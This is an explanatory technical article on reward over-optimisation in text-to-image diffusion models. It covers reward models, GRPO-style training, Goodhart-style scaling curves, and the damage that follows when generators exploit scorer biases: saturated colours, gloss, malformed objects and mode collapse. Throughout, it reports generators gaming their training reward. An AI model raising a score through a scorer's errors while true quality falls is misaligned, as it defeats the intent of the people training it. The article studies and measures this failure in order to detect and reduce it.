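# Reward over-optimisation in text-to-image diffusion models, and why aesthetic reward models need repeated retuning

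## How is an image generator trained to score well on looks?

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Imagen, is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, after which it can imitate almost anything in the collection, including the ugly pictures. Many developers then add a second stage that uses a separate network, called the reward model. This network takes each generated image, usually with its prompt, and returns a score meant to predict how much a person would like the image. Training then adjusts the generator to raise this score.

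The second stage improves the pictures only up to a point. After that, the score keeps rising while the pictures stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. When the generator raises its score through a particular error in the scorer, they call this reward hacking, though many papers use the two terms interchangeably. A reward model trained on older images and choices also gradually stops ranking new images well, as generators improve and product teams want different styles, such as photorealism or illustration. Teams therefore repeatedly collect new preferences and retrain or replace their scorers.

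The base model is the generator before reward training. A fixed reward model is one whose weights do not change while the generator trains against it, which is the usual setup.

### From noise to image

Nearly all the generators in this literature are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, give the newcomer's version: training corrupts real images on purpose, and the network learns to undo the corruption. In rectified flow, the variant behind FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the corruption is a straight-line blend:

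x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

x_0 is a clean image, x_1 is pure random noise, and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (all noise). The network receives the blend of the two, the value of t and the prompt, and predicts the velocity v = x_1 − x_0, which points from the image to the noise. Training penalises the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the sampler draws fresh noise at t = 1, gets a velocity from the network, takes a small step against it, and repeats until t = 0. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 as the default number of these steps, or timesteps, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The early steps determine the picture's layout, and the late ones determine its texture and colour.

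Older diffusion models blend image and noise on a different schedule and predict the noise instead of a velocity. The difference matters little in practice. In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) write both as one update rule. After some rescaling, the next state equals the current state plus the network's output times a step size. To save computation, Stable Diffusion applies the rule to a compressed version of the image, and a decoder produces the pixels at the end.

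Left to itself, this process follows the prompt rather loosely. Prompt guidance (the technical name is classifier-free guidance) tightens the link. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = w · (prediction with prompt) + (1 − w) · (prediction without prompt)

With w = 1, the prediction doesn't change. With w = 7.5, which Wu, Hao and colleagues used in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the sampler starts from the promptless prediction and moves 7.5 times the distance from there to the prompted prediction. Guidance makes a large difference to scores. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions, Liu and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 0.63. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and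 colleagues (2025) switch guidance off and start from 0.24 with the same generator.

### Building a reward model

The raw material is the preference pair: two images for one prompt, and a label saying which of them a person preferred. To turn such labels into a scorer, researchers assume that the chance of preferring one image depends only on how far its score lies above the other's. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952:

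P(w preferred to l) = σ(r_w − r_l) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l))

Here r is the score, and the subscripts w and l stand for winner and loser. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l) over all the pairs. If the network scores the preferred image 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the gap is 1. The model's predicted probability of the human's actual choice is then σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and the training step would raise the preferred image's score relative to the other's by a larger amount. At a gap of 3, the loss is only 0.05, so there is little left to correct.

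The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five to every image's score changes nothing. The scale is also a matter of convention. Liu and colleagues report values around 22 for a scorer called PickScore, while Wu and colleagues report values around 0.25 for the same scorer. More importantly, the loss constrains the network only on the kinds of images that people compared. Its scores for other kinds of images are unpredictable, and a generator in training can produce thousands of such images.

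Most teams build the scorer from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, called CLIPScore, is a crude measure of how well an image matches its prompt. Fine-tuning CLIP, or a similar network such as BLIP, on preference pairs produces a scorer that predicts which image people will prefer. Newer reward models, such as HPSv3, are built on vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images.

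Four scorers are common. The LAION aesthetic predictor takes an image and scores its aesthetic quality from 1 to 10. PickScore is a CLIP model fine-tuned on a large set of human choices between images generated from the same prompt. The Human Preference Score (HPS), at least up to version 2.1, was trained in much the same way on different data. ImageReward was trained on human assessments of prompts together with their images.

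Unlike the other three, the aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong animal loses no points. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward do receive the prompt, but each combines prompt match and visual appeal into a single number, so a rise in that number does not show which of the two improved. A generator trained against any of these models can also exceed the intended range of that model's scores. Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against the aesthetic predictor and reached an average of 10.36 on a scale meant to end at 10.

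### Raising the score

The most obvious way to train a generator against a reward model is direct reward backpropagation. The reward is a differentiable function of the image, and the image is a differentiable function of the generator's weights, through every denoising step. The training code can therefore pass the reward model's gradient back through the image and into the generator, and change each weight in the direction that raises the score. This is difficult because the chain of denoising steps is long. According to *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), storing the intermediate results of dozens of network passes takes a prohibitive amount of memory, and gradients tend to explode on the way back.

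The early methods therefore trained only the end of the process. ReFL, released with ImageReward, stops denoising at a random step near the end, estimates the finished image from there, scores the estimate and corrects that one step. DRaFT trains the last K steps, and its least demanding version trains only the last one. This shortcut works poorly when the reward depends on layout. Wu and colleagues rewarded mirror symmetry and gave each method two hours on four A100 GPUs. Variants of ReFL, DRaFT and a similar method, AlignProp, left the asymmetry measure between 0.725 and 0.784. Their own method, DRTune, blocks the gradient at the network's input, which reduces the computation needed to train early steps. It lowered the measure to 0.055. On HPS v2.1 its lead was slight, at 40.63 against 39.43 for the best ReFL variant.

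LeapAlign, the latest method in this line of work, replaces the long generation path with two leaps between randomly chosen timesteps, which keeps memory use constant and allows any step to be trained. Liang and colleagues also borrow a precaution from ReFL. They set the loss to max(0, λ − reward), which falls to zero once an image's reward passes the threshold λ, so the image no longer affects training.

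A second method, the policy gradient, comes from reinforcement learning and does not need a gradient from the scorer, so the scorer can be a black box, even a program that counts objects. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins et al., 2023) treats denoising as a chain of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the current noisy image, the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next, and the reward arrives only when the picture is finished. The algorithm generates images, scores them, and raises the probability of each step that led to an image in proportion to that image's score. It converges more slowly than backpropagation because it estimates by trial and error what backpropagation computes directly.

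Fan and colleagues also added a KL penalty to the training objective, a restraint the field still uses. They argued that training on a learned reward alone risks overfitting to the reward and losing the base model's skill. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty term penalises the generator at each step for moving away from the base model. Kevin Black and colleagues independently developed a similar algorithm, DDPO, in the same year. Both algorithms have mostly fallen out of use because, according to Xue and colleagues, they become unstable on sets of more than about a hundred prompts.

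What replaced them is group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, which researchers first used on language models. Its central idea is to grade on a curve. For each prompt the generator produces a group of G images, the reward model scores them, and each image gets an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Take four images with scores of 21, 22, 22 and 23. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the steps that led to the last image more likely and those that led to the first less likely, and leaves the middle two alone. (Scores of 21.9, 22, 22 and 22.1 would produce exactly the same advantages.)

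The full objective, as Deng, Yan and colleagues restate it in *DenseGRPO* (2026), averages the following quantity over all images and timesteps:

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · D_KL(generator ‖ reference)

Here ρ is the probability of a denoising step under the updated generator divided by its probability under the generator that produced the image. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ further than ε from 1 in a single round. The last term is the KL penalty, weighted by β. The reference is normally the base model. For flow-matching models, the penalty is a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the generator and the reference predict.

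Flow models needed one change before GRPO could train them. Their sampler is deterministic after the initial noise, so its steps have no probabilities for GRPO to raise. In concurrent work, Liu and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both converted this sampler into one that adds fresh noise at each step, with a correction that leaves the distribution of images at every timestep unchanged. Liu and colleagues also found that training images could be generated in 10 steps instead of the full 40, which made training more than four times faster. Their method, Flow-GRPO, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, from 59% to 92% on rendering requested text, and from 21.72 to 23.31 on PickScore.

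Xue and colleagues' DanceGRPO uses the same advantage formula but omits the KL penalty by default, because they saw minimal difference without it. Whether the penalty prevents over-optimisation is in dispute. They compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with HPS v2.1 as the reward. The untrained generator scored 0.239. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached 0.241, DDPO 0.297, ReFL 0.357 and DanceGRPO 0.365. Because these scores come from the training reward itself, they measure how well each method raises that reward, not how the pictures look.

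GRPO also assigns credit crudely, rewarding or punishing every step, good or bad, according to a single score for the finished image. Deng and colleagues try to fix this by completing the image from each intermediate state, scoring the result, and crediting each step with the change in reward it caused.

DiffusionNFT takes yet another route and drops the step probabilities altogether. Zheng and colleagues generate a group of images with any sampler they like and convert each score into a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the group's average. Then they add noise to the finished images, just as in ordinary pretraining, and train the network on this loss:

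r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

Here v is the true velocity, and v⁺ and v⁻ are two blends of the old and new networks' predictions. In the simplest setting, v⁺ is the new prediction and v⁻ lies equally far on the opposite side of the old one. Fitting v⁺ to high-scoring images pulls the new network towards them, and fitting v⁻ to low-scoring images pushes it away from those. The low-scoring images are essential, since training on the high-scoring ones alone led to collapse. In direct comparisons, Zheng and colleagues found their method 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. It raised the guidance-free generator's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed guidance and more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95.

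### No answer key for looks

Reinforcement learning has had its clearest successes in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one or run the code against tests. Parts of image generation allow similar checks. For counting, Liu and colleagues use the reward 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref, so a picture with three giraffes scores 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. For lettering, they count the character edits needed to turn the text in the picture into the text in the prompt. There is no such check for beauty or for whether a photograph looks real. The only ground truth is people's judgements, which differ, and people cannot judge every image in a training run. A learned model has to score the images instead, and its errors become part of what the generator is trained towards. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes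 visual generators as more susceptible than language models to reward hacking, which means exploiting shortcuts that raise the score while perceived quality falls.

### The curve that rises and falls

The standard account of over-optimisation comes from earlier work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the word for optimising against a learned reward model so hard that performance on the true objective gets worse. They present it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

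Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of the output throughout training, and collecting that many human labels costs too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of texts, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

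The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, flattened, and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, a measure of the distance travelled. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed

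R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The entire gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the result at n = 60,000. They concede that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

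Ordinary noise in the proxy does not explain why the true score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, picking outputs with high proxy scores would partly favour those whose noise happened to be high. The true score would then rise less than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues show this algebraically and conclude that the fall they observed requires either less well-behaved noise or another mechanism. One plausible explanation is that the proxy's errors grow as the outputs move away from its training data.

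Larger proxies and more preference data both raised the gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise sooner, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Until recently, it was unclear how much the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a bigger version of the experiment, again on language models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence from the base model. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the base model brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. More comparisons raise that limit, but slowly. Taken at face value,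 the formula implies that going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by about a tenth.

The definition also applies to images, but the divergence on the curve's horizontal axis is harder to measure. For an image generator, the relevant divergence is between distributions of finished images, and it has no closed form. Fan and colleagues could compute only an upper bound, by adding up the divergences of all the denoising steps. A KL figure from an image paper therefore cannot be compared directly with the peak that Gao and colleagues found.

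## What happens to the images when a reward is pushed too far?

People can often see over-optimisation in the images without measuring anything. Colours become too strong, skin starts to shine, unrequested ornaments appear, and eventually different random seeds produce almost the same picture. Most of the published evidence is informal, with teams describing some samples from a generator they trained, and only a few teams quantified what they saw.

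### Colour and light

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the most specific claims about colour: training against HPSv2 leads to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposed regions. The paper gives no measurements of hue or brightness, and the only support it cites is the papers that introduced the three scorers. One could test the claims properly with little effort by generating images from the same prompts and seeds before and after training and comparing their average hue and brightness.

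Other teams' observations support part of the claim. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* and tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. Training against HPSv2 made the animals more colourful and less photorealistic, but the paper does not mention a red tint.

Papers disagree about how PickScore affects colour. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a scorer to select the best image from a batch, added noise to it, generated new versions, and repeated this for several rounds. With PickScore as the scorer, the colours became over-saturated. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of inpainting (filling in a masked part of an image), reports that PickScore led to dim lighting and muted colours, while HPSv2 led to bright lighting and vivid colours. Neither description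 of PickScore's effects mentions purple. Ma and colleagues also trained a generator against ImageReward, and they do not mention overexposure.

The inpainting experiments suggest why such accounts can disagree. For each masked image, the researchers generated 16 fillings, scored them with one reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair for direct preference optimisation. They trained both BrushNet, whose pictures are already vibrant, and FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures are plain. After training with HPSv2, FLUX.1 Fill produced attractive images, while BrushNet produced glaring light, fussy detail and unnatural colour. PickScore suited BrushNet better, raising its average GPT-4 rating on the BrushBench test set from 79.4 to 82.7, compared with 79.9 for HPSv2. FLUX.1 Fill's rating rose from 83.9 to 84.7 with HPSv2 and to 84.2 with PickScore.

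So how much harm a scorer's bias does depends on where the generator starts. Extra credit for vivid colour improves a generator whose images are dull but spoils one whose images are already vivid. Both effects can occur in a single training run, as a generator that starts out dull reaches the range of vividness that people like and then goes past it.

### Shine, ornament and style

When Shen and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev using DanceGRPO, with HPSv2.1 as the reward, the images were often too glossy, with pronounced highlights along edges. The reward rose, but human raters found them less realistic than images from the original model.

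Shen and colleagues also ran one of the few human tests aimed at reward hacking itself. They trained three versions of FLUX against PickScore, one on the first and noisiest quarter of the denoising process, one on the last and least noisy quarter, and one on the whole process. For each of 200 prompts, annotators checked the three images for signs of hacking, such as too much saturation, too much smoothness or missing detail, and marked the worst one as hacked. The version trained only on the last quarter was marked far more often. Shen and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to PickScore's bias towards smooth images, which fits with the late steps setting texture. The test compares the three versions only with one another, so it does not show how much worse any of them looks than the original FLUX.

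Other teams report too much detail, not too little. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor, and it sometimes produced elaborate images when the prompt called for a simple style. Ma and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DanceGRPO for 300 iterations against each of four scorers. All four improved the pictures, but the HPSv2 version tended to add meaningless accessories, objects missing from the prompt, and decorative glows and spots of light. (Ma and colleagues were presenting HPSv3 as a better scorer than HPSv2, and their evidence here is a set of sample images.)

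These reports are compatible if "detail" covers both fine texture and the number of things in the scene. A portrait can gain jewellery, sparks and a busy background while the skin loses its pores.

Sometimes the whole style drifts. Ma and colleagues found that the open-source aesthetic predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so they trained their own version on 20,000 annotated images before using it to select photographs. In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO and with a related method, B²-DiffuRL. As the reward rose, the dog in images for the prompt "a dog washing dishes" became increasingly cartoonish and over-saturated.

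### Malformed objects

A picture can have pleasing colours and still contain an impossibly shaped tennis racket. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of damage come from particular rewards and which are common to all of them.

The generator was Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Janus-Pro is an autoregressive model, not a diffusion model, so it has no denoising timesteps. It produces an image one discrete token at a time, much as a language model produces text.

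They trained it with four rewards:

- HPS alone
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

The training schedule was about 3,000 steps, and the team tracked eight automatic measures. Each generator improved mainly on its own reward and on closely related measures. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered object correctness and prompt match, and the images had vibrant backgrounds and over-saturated colours. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM improved prompt match but lowered the aesthetic and preference scores, and it produced simple, less varied scenes built around one or two objects. Three measures that no run used as a reward (PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward) did not rise consistently in any run. The combined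 run was steadier and made moderate gains both in aesthetic and preference scores and in prompt match, though its images still looked saturated and unrealistic.

The measurements from the HPS run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Hong and colleagues plot its curves only up to that point and do not explain the collapse. If the HPS score itself fell, training had broken down, which differs from ordinary over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising.

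All four rewards also led to structural faults, such as distorted rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether reward models penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair shared a prompt, and human judges had labelled one free of artifacts and the other faulty. A pair counted as correct if the reward model scored the artifact-free image higher, and a tie counted as half correct.

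| Scorer | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Faulty image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
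| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing would get 101 of the 202 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so HPS's 108 is no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor's 84 is more than two standard deviations below chance, so it tends to score the faulty image higher. Grounding DINO and ORM gave most pairs identical scores, but they were right about three times in four when the scores differed. Training a generator against either of them therefore does little to encourage or discourage malformed objects.

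ArtifactReward is the team's own remedy. It consists of an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a carefully tuned question. An automatic procedure starts from a plain question about unrealistic artifacts, collects the images that the model misjudges, rewrites the question in the light of those errors, and keeps the versions that work best. One resulting question asks about irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The score is the model's probability of answering "no", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1:

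score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

For one pair, showing rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS scored the faulty image slightly higher than the good one, at 0.336 against 0.329. ArtifactReward gave the good image 0.75 and the faulty one 0.27. The tuning needed only about 200 labelled examples. Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept those examples separate from the 202 test pairs, so the 80% figure may be somewhat inflated.

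They then added ArtifactReward to each training reward and tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require background knowledge. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

| Generator | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
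| Janus-Pro 1B, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B, HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Janus-Pro 7B, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B, HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

HPS training raised the small generator's realism score from 0.355 to 0.452 but lowered the large generator's. The starting point may explain the difference, as it did for inpainting. The small generator's images may have been so poor that training it to make attractive pictures also made them more believable. Hong and colleagues do not say which training step produced the HPS generators they tested, so these may date from before the collapse. Faithfulness scores from EvalAlign, a different automatic judge, fell slightly after HPS training for both sizes, from 0.764 to 0.757 and from 0.869 to 0.854.

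At both sizes, HPS with ArtifactReward gave higher realism and a lower aesthetic score than HPS alone. Hong and colleagues attribute the aesthetic loss to weaker colours. If they are right, over-saturation somewhat raises GPT-4o's aesthetic rating. They report no human ratings of the trained generators, so even the gain in realism is based on other models' ratings.

The test on 202 pairs also applies to diffusion models, because a scorer receives only a finished image and its prompt. The saturation under HPS applies too, since Clark et al. and Ma et al. saw similar effects in Stable Diffusion. The figure of 1,200 steps comes from one training set-up and is a poor guide to others. The evidence on malformed objects in diffusion models is weaker. Ma et al. report fewer artifacts and distortions after training against HPSv3 than against older scorers, but they give no counts.

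### The same picture from every seed

When Clark and colleagues trained against the aesthetic predictor, the images of animals improved at first, but the generator later collapsed to producing very similar high-reward images. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names this failure preference mode collapse and introduces a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure it.

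Training can produce near-identical images even if the reward model captures human taste perfectly. A reward model scores one image at a time, so variety does not raise the score. If training only maximises the average score for a prompt, the generator can do no better than return the highest-scoring image every time. Better preference data can therefore correct a colour bias but will not, by itself, keep the images varied.

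Someone who sees only one image per prompt will miss the collapse, so researchers generate many images and measure how much they differ. LPIPS compares two images using the internal features of a vision network. When its average over images from the same prompt is close to zero, the images are nearly identical. The Inception Score uses an image classifier:

IS = exp( average over images of D_KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

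p(y|x) is the classifier's guess about the content of image x, and p(y) is its average guess over all the images. The score is high when the classifier is sure about each image and the images cover many classes. It can miss exactly the failure that Clark and colleagues saw, because prompts for 45 different animals cover many classes even if each prompt yields only one picture.

Neupane and colleagues plot CLIPScore against the Inception Score throughout training. This lets readers compare how well each method's images match the prompt at the same level of diversity, rather than at the end of training, when one method may have lost more diversity than another.

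### Detecting the damage

The easiest check on a training run is a held-out scorer, one not used in the training. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained generators against the aesthetic predictor alone, then compared them at matched aesthetic scores on 12 other measures: three preference scorers and three measures each of fidelity, diversity and visual richness. Without matched scores, a method that had barely changed the generator would look safe.

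A held-out scorer can share the training scorer's errors, though. The aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 are all built on CLIP, and whatever CLIP fails to register, such as a sixth finger, may be missing from all three scores. Suppose that each score is the true quality Q plus an error:

S₁ = Q + e₁ (training scorer)

S₂ = Q + e₂ (held-out scorer)

If the errors are normally distributed with equal spread and correlation ρ, then images whose e₁ is higher by 1 have an e₂ that is higher by ρ on average. With ρ = 0.6, the held-out score rises by 0.6 even though the true quality has not changed. The two scorers disagree only by the part of the error they do not share.

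*Follow-Your-Preference* contains what looks like a real case. The researchers gave HPSv2 more candidate images to choose from and, separately, trained on more preference pairs. As they scaled up, scores from the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all rose, but GPT-4's rating fell markedly in the later stages. The researchers suspect that the four scorers share biases. They also acknowledge that they haven't tested their assumption that GPT-4 is the ideal judge, so the case is only suggestive. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that training against PickScore also raised the HPSv2 score fairly well. They counted this as generalisation, but it could equally reflect a bias the two scorers share.

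A fall in a held-out score is therefore more informative than a rise, but it needs interpretation too, as the lower aesthetic scores with ArtifactReward show.

Human comparison remains the reference, but the answer depends on how the question is worded. The same person may choose a saturated image as the more beautiful of two but not as the one that looks more like a photograph. Shen and colleagues had annotators grade prompt match, realism, detail and aesthetics separately on a four-level scale, with five annotators for each of 500 prompts. Collecting these 2,500 assessments per generator is practical for a final comparison but not for every checkpoint of a training run.

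*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested, which a checker can spot in one image. A gradual shift towards photorealism is harder to recognise from a single image, and the check for it compares each image with the frozen base model's image for the same prompt.

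## Why does training overshoot, and does restraining the generator prevent it?

A generator that produces garish colours by the end of a training run often made better pictures earlier in the run. This can happen even if the scorer ranks all of its training data correctly, as a hypothetical example shows.

Let s be an image's saturation, and suppose that people's true rating of the image is 2s − s², which peaks at s = 1. Suppose also that none of the scorer's training images had s above 1. Within that range people always prefer more saturation, so the scorer learns to return s itself as the reward.

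| Saturation | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

A generator that starts at s = 0.5 improves until s = 1. Its quality is back to the starting level at s = 1.5 and falls to zero at s = 2, although the reward has quadrupled by then. The reward has the same slope everywhere, while the slope of the quality curve is 2 − 2s, which reaches zero at s = 1 and is negative after that. Training follows only the reward's slope, so it doesn't slow down when quality peaks.

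The scorer would also rank more images of the same kind correctly, so testing it on them would not expose the flaw. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, point out that training can quickly take the generator beyond the kinds of images the scorer learned from. The scorer overrates some of these unfamiliar images and underrates others, but the errors do not cancel out, because training moves the generator towards the overrated ones.

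A flawed scorer therefore causes overshooting under any algorithm that keeps raising the score. The algorithm affects how fast the generator overshoots and what else it loses.

### Small gaps, full-size updates

GRPO calculates each image's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the image's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The standard deviation is about 0.112, and the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the images instead score 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304, the gaps and the standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, so the advantages are the same.

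This does the most harm when true quality has little room to improve. In the invented example, four images with saturations of 0.998, 0.999, 1.000 and 1.001 differ in true quality by at most 0.000004. GRPO would still give the most saturated one an advantage of 1.34 and push the generator at full strength past the quality peak.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an illusory advantage. Normalisation turns negligible score differences into large updates, so the generator learns from fluctuations and from the scorer's biases. Shrinking or clipping the advantages would reduce the effect but not remove it. The paper proposes replacing absolute scores with win rates. A preference model compares the images in a group two at a time, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

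Win rates do not automatically make the updates smaller. If one image beats the other three, the next beats two and the next beats one, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. GRPO's usual normalisation turns these into ±1.34 and ±0.45 again. The benefit has to come from the comparisons. *Pref-GRPO* argues that the order in which a pairwise model ranks images is more stable than small differences between separate scores. If the model cannot tell two images apart and chooses between them inconsistently, their win rates should also be close.

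He and colleagues object that the remedy takes too much computation and works only with preference-based rewards. They use groups of 24 images, each of which requires 24 individual scores but 276 pairwise comparisons. They suggest not dividing by the standard deviation, so that small differences in reward produce small updates. Dividing by the spread of rewards across a whole batch of prompts would have a similar effect.

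They tested the simpler fix on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval, the object-and-position benchmark, as the reward. It barely slowed learning, with a final GenEval score of 0.94 instead of 0.95. The average HPSv3 score, which training did not use, fell from 9.70 to 6.73 under ordinary GRPO and to 6.91 with the fix. When the reward was for rendering text correctly, the final HPSv3 score was 8.32 with the fix and 8.11 without it. So normalisation accounts for only a small part of the damage in these runs. But both rewards are checks with fairly coarse scores. The fix might matter more for a scorer such as HPS, which often gives similar images almost identical scores.

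### Uneven pressure on the denoising steps

GRPO relies on clipping to limit large updates in either direction. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that in diffusion models, clipping works in only one direction.

Clipping limits ρ, the ratio of a denoising step's new probability to its old one. A language model picks each word from a list of probabilities. A diffusion sampler instead adds Gaussian noise to a predicted next state, which gives

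log ρ = −‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²dt) − (Δμ · z) / (σ√dt)

Here Δμ is the difference between the old and new predictions, z is the random noise, and σ√dt is the amount of noise added at that step. The second term averages to zero and the first is never positive, so log ρ is below zero on average. Steps that led to good images therefore rarely reach the upper limit, where clipping would restrain them. In Wang and colleagues' measurements of Flow-GRPO, none reached it at any timestep. Many crossed the lower limit, which restrains updates away from bad images, but only at the last timestep.

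The size of the update also depends on the timestep. In Flow-GRPO, the gradients varied about twentyfold across timesteps and were largest at the late, low-noise steps. GRPO-Guard adds the missing ‖Δμ‖² term back to log ρ, rescales the result so that its spread is similar at every step, and reweights the gradients. These changes cut the variation to about 2.5-fold.

Wang and colleagues tested whether image quality fell less by averaging the scores from three models not used in training (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), with the untrained generator's average set to 1. The two runs in each pair finished with almost equal training rewards.

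| Generator and training reward | Ordinary GRPO | With GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text rendering | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 0.96 | 1.02 |

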